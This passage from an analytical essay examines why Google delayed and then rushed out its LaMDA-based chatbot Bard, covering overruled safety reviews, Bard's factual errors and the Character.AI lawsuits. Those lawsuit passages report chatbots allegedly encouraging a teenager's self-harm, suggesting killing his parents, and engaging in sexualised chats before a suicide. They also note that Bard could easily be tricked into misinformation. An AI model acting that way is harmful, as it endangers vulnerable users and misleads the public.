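Pichai's order counts against the idea that nobody at Google could approve a chatbot. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, published in April 2023, describes Walker's meeting with the council. Jen Gennai, the head of the responsible innovation team, attended and later told her staff about it. In a recording that reporters heard, she said Walker had told the executives, "This is the company priority," asked for their concerns and urged them to get in line. Some replied that they would maintain safety standards.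 The council was still an obstacle, but a determined chief executive could get a launch through it in just over three months. This might have been harder in 2021, when Pichai had no emergency to point to.

### What testers and reviewers said about Bard

By Google's count, about 80,000 employees tried Bard before the public could. One called it "a pathological liar", another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) took these comments from screenshots and internal discussions. They are real complaints,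 but they don't show how often Bard failed, because testers share the worst answers.

The professional reviewers' assessments are better evidence. In March two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's launch. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg reported that she overruled her team's finding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, possibly some of the same people.

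Gennai gave each newspaper a reply:

- She told The New York Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had "actually added more risks and harms".
- She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

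Neither reply, as printed, denies that the two reviewers had advised against the launch. Google later told WIRED that no team with a say in the launch had done so. That statement and the account of the reviewers' advice can both be true if the reviewers had no formal say. But Google's own outline of an ordinary AI Principles review ends with reviewers deciding whether a project should go ahead. By calling Bard an experiment, Google seems to have moved that decision from the reviewers to executives.

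Workers told Bloomberg that managers had instructed safety and ethics staff not to obstruct the new AI products or try to kill them. If that is accurate, at least some of these staff had previously been able to slow a product. Two employees also said that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products. That is hard to reconcile with the council's 2021 ruling that every language model needed a full review before launch. The reviewers may have had more power in practice than the formal rules gave them, or Google may have applied its ruling unevenly.

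### Evidence that the standard changed

Google never published the standard that LaMDA had to meet, but Gennai described part of an internal standard in December 2022. Google scored its products in several categories for release readiness. In some, such as child safety, a product still had to reach 100%. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she told her team that they might not need 99% and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough, Bloomberg reported.

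That would have allowed a shortfall of 15 to 20 points instead of 1. The article does not explain how Google calculated the scores, so it is unclear how many more biased replies the change would have allowed. Gennai was also only suggesting a compromise, and nobody has published LaMDA's or Bard's score. Still, her remark is the most direct evidence that Google lowered its standard rather than waiting for its chatbot to meet it.

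The January slides also support the view that Google worried most about mistakes in search. They listed accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation as priorities for a planned demonstration of chat in search. For other products, Google had what The New York Times called "a lower bar" and would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output rather than prevent it. The slides named copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's main risks. Lost advertising was not among them, but a company defending itself in an antitrust case might have avoided putting that concern in writing.

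Bard's launch shows that false and biased answers were not enough, by themselves, to keep a Google chatbot from the public. Google's earlier worries about them may still have been sincere, since a company may refuse a risk when it loses nothing by waiting but accept the same risk once waiting would hurt it. The launch also doesn't show why Google's standard for release had been higher before, since concern for users and concern for its reputation would both have kept it high.

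Ten months before Google launched Bard, Microsoft employees warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot anyway. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that could be fixed later, according to The New York Times. Microsoft had a small share of the search market and a different review system from Google's, yet both companies accepted more risk in the same few months. This suggests that competition mattered more than anything particular to Google's committees.

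### Google's case for launching

Google's defenders can say that Bard in March 2023 differed from the LaMDA of 2022 in more than name. At first Google admitted people only from a waiting list in the United States and Britain. Krawczyk told First Round Review that people inside and outside the company had tried to make Bard misbehave. The team prevented it from answering some ordinary but risky questions, such as how much Tylenol to give a child with a fever, and held back its programming features for a few weeks because they were not good enough. Bard showed each answer only when it was complete, which let Google check it for copyrighted text first. Some employees told Bloomberg that these checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

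The safeguards did not remove the known faults. *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up* (Meyer, 2023) recounts that two weeks after the launch, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that people could easily trick Bard into producing misinformation. By then Google had replaced LaMDA in Bard with a larger model, PaLM. Krawczyk had told employees a month earlier that Bard and ChatGPT were "not knowledge models" and were poor at keeping their text factual. Google therefore knew about the problem when it launched Bard, and acknowledged it.

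Krawczyk's second argument was that ChatGPT had changed what the public would accept by showing people that the technology was exciting as well as risky. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also expected the public to forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. Krawczyk said the label was there to set expectations. Meta had neglected this precaution with Galactica, and it took Google almost no effort. Google had already presented LaMDA as experimental in AI Test Kitchen, but now it believed the label would work for open conversation too.

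He also argued that a chatbot improves fastest when the public uses it. Engineers who knew about RLHF understood that public feedback would quickly improve Bard. This made it easier to win support for releasing an imperfect product, although he said that getting everyone to agree was not easy. Shazeer had seen the effect at Character, where engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he used feedback from users to adjust its chatbots, according to an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. While Google waited, its rivals were collecting feedback that it did not have.

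This argument was just as good in 2021, when Google could have collected the feedback before anyone else. It supports the view that the delay was a mistake more strongly than the view that something about the technology made March 2023 the right moment. Competition did add a new risk to waiting, because users might get used to another company's chatbot and Google would lose them.

### The telescope error

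Bard made its best-known mistake before the public could use it. In an advertisement for its launch, it said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Conversation explained that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken them. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February 2023. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value.

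This seems to confirm Jeff Dean's warning, two months earlier, that Google had more to lose from a false answer than a start-up did. ChatGPT made mistakes every day without any comparable result. Even if the error caused only a tenth of the fall, that loss would equal the $10 billion in the hypothetical example of an incumbent weighing a chatbot scandal.

There is no good way to tell how much of the sell-off in Alphabet shares the error caused. Google also held an event that Wednesday that "failed to dazzle", according to TechCentral, and investors feared that it was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft had just announced that it would build ChatGPT's technology into Bing and its office software, and its shares rose 3%. If investors sold Alphabet because it had been slow, their sales would be evidence that caution had hurt the company, which is nearly the opposite of what Dean had warned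 about.

Alphabet's share price was also volatile, having lost 40% in 2022 and regained 15% in the first weeks of 2023. A fall in the share price reflects what investors expect, not whether people trust Google Search less. The reputational explanation assumed that a chatbot's errors would reduce that trust, and the telescope error did not test this assumption.

Google's response is more informative. Three days after the fall, Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of search, told a German newspaper that such systems could give a "convincing but completely fictitious answer", Fortune (2023) reported. Google released Bard less than six weeks later. If fear of an embarrassing mistake had been enough on its own to keep a chatbot from the public, Google should have delayed the launch for longer after its worst chatbot embarrassment yet.

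### Character.AI after its release

De Freitas and Shazeer's company eventually had more than 20 million monthly users. In August 2024, Google rehired both men and licensed some of the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard.

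In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide at 14 after sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Other families also sued. One alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The families accused the company of negligence, deceptive trade practices, selling a defective product and, in some cases, wrongful death. Garcia also sued Google, Shazeer and De Freitas.

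The families' lawyers argued that Google shared responsibility because Character's two founders had developed the technology while working on LaMDA, and had left after Google refused to release their chatbot. If Google refused because it thought the chatbot was dangerous, the refusal could help show that it knew of the danger when it later did business with Character. But without Google's internal documents, this allegation by one side in a lawsuit adds little to what was known about why Google refused, since reporters had already described the refusal.

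A trial might have brought such documents out, but the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character, both founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases. The judge in Florida dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies did not disclose the terms, the filings contained no admission of liability, and no court ruled on what Google had known.

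Character filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Two days later a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale of the company must deal with its safety and privacy problems. They claimed Character had marketed its chatbots as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

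This is weak evidence that Google had been right about LaMDA, because the harm that the families alleged depended on how Character designed and sold its product, not only on the kind of model it used. Character sold companionship, and its users formed long attachments to invented personalities. Many of those users were teenagers, and the company did not ban open-ended chats for under-18s until October 2025. Google could have released LaMDA only to adults, as a tool for answering questions or drafting text.

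Families have also sued OpenAI over suicides they blame on ChatGPT, a general assistant, so the difference between the two kinds of product isn't complete. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death of a 16-year-old in one of those cases. Before Bard's launch, Gennai's team had listed harm to emotionally attached users among its concerns about chatbots, and the LaMDA paper had warned that people might treat a chatbot as a person. Character's history makes these worries look reasonable, but it doesn't show that they were the reason for any refusal. The accounts of the refusals mention safety and fairness in general, not attachment.

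Character also shows why testing before launch might not have settled the question. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each month (an invented rate). With 20 million users, that is 20 people a month. Google collected 8,000 conversations to improve LaMDA's safety, and a test of 8,000 people would most likely have found no such case. A company can therefore find no serious harm in testing and still cause it once millions of people use its product, and a public release is the only practical way to learn the rate.

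The bankruptcy is also relevant to the commercial explanation. Character had a popular chatbot but could not cover its costs. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) noted its struggle to earn revenue as well as the lawsuits. That fits Timnit Gebru's view that Google saw little to gain from a chatbot in 2021. But Google had its own chips and data centres and an enormous advertising business, so one start-up's failure is weak evidence of what Google could have earned.

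### What insiders said later

People who worked at Google still disagree about whether it waited too long. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, told Bloomberg in April 2023 that he saw "some positive changes" coming from the code red. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a researcher who resigned that year, partly over what he called research censorship, thought the risks of modern AI far outweighed its benefits and told The New York Times, "It's premature deployment." Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of the Ethical AI team, said she had tried to help Google release products responsibly, but that the company had "really shot themselves in the foot". She was objecting to how Google treated the people who might have made an earlier release safe, not to releasing chatbots.

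Three people with knowledge of the process told the same newspaper that Google had judged Meena too risky to release. Their statements support Nemade's account of the refusal, which is the only one from a named person, but some of them may have already spoken to the Wall Street Journal. "Too risky" could mean a risk to users or to Google.

Pichai has defended the delay, most recently in April 2026, when he said that Google had a higher bar for quality. Brin was more critical in his Stanford talk in December 2025, where he called OpenAI's decision to go ahead with the technology "a super smart insight" and said that Google had underinvested in it. If he is right, Google had less to release in 2022 than it could have had, and its caution about releasing a chatbot was only part of the mistake.

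In the same talk, a student asked Brin how young entrepreneurs could avoid repeating earlier mistakes. Brin cited Google Glass, the computerised spectacles that Google had promoted with a skydiving stunt. He said he had "jumped the gun" by trying to sell them before they were cheap or polished enough, and he advised the students to develop an idea fully before raising the public's expectations. That advice would have supported the people who wanted to wait before releasing LaMDA in 2021.
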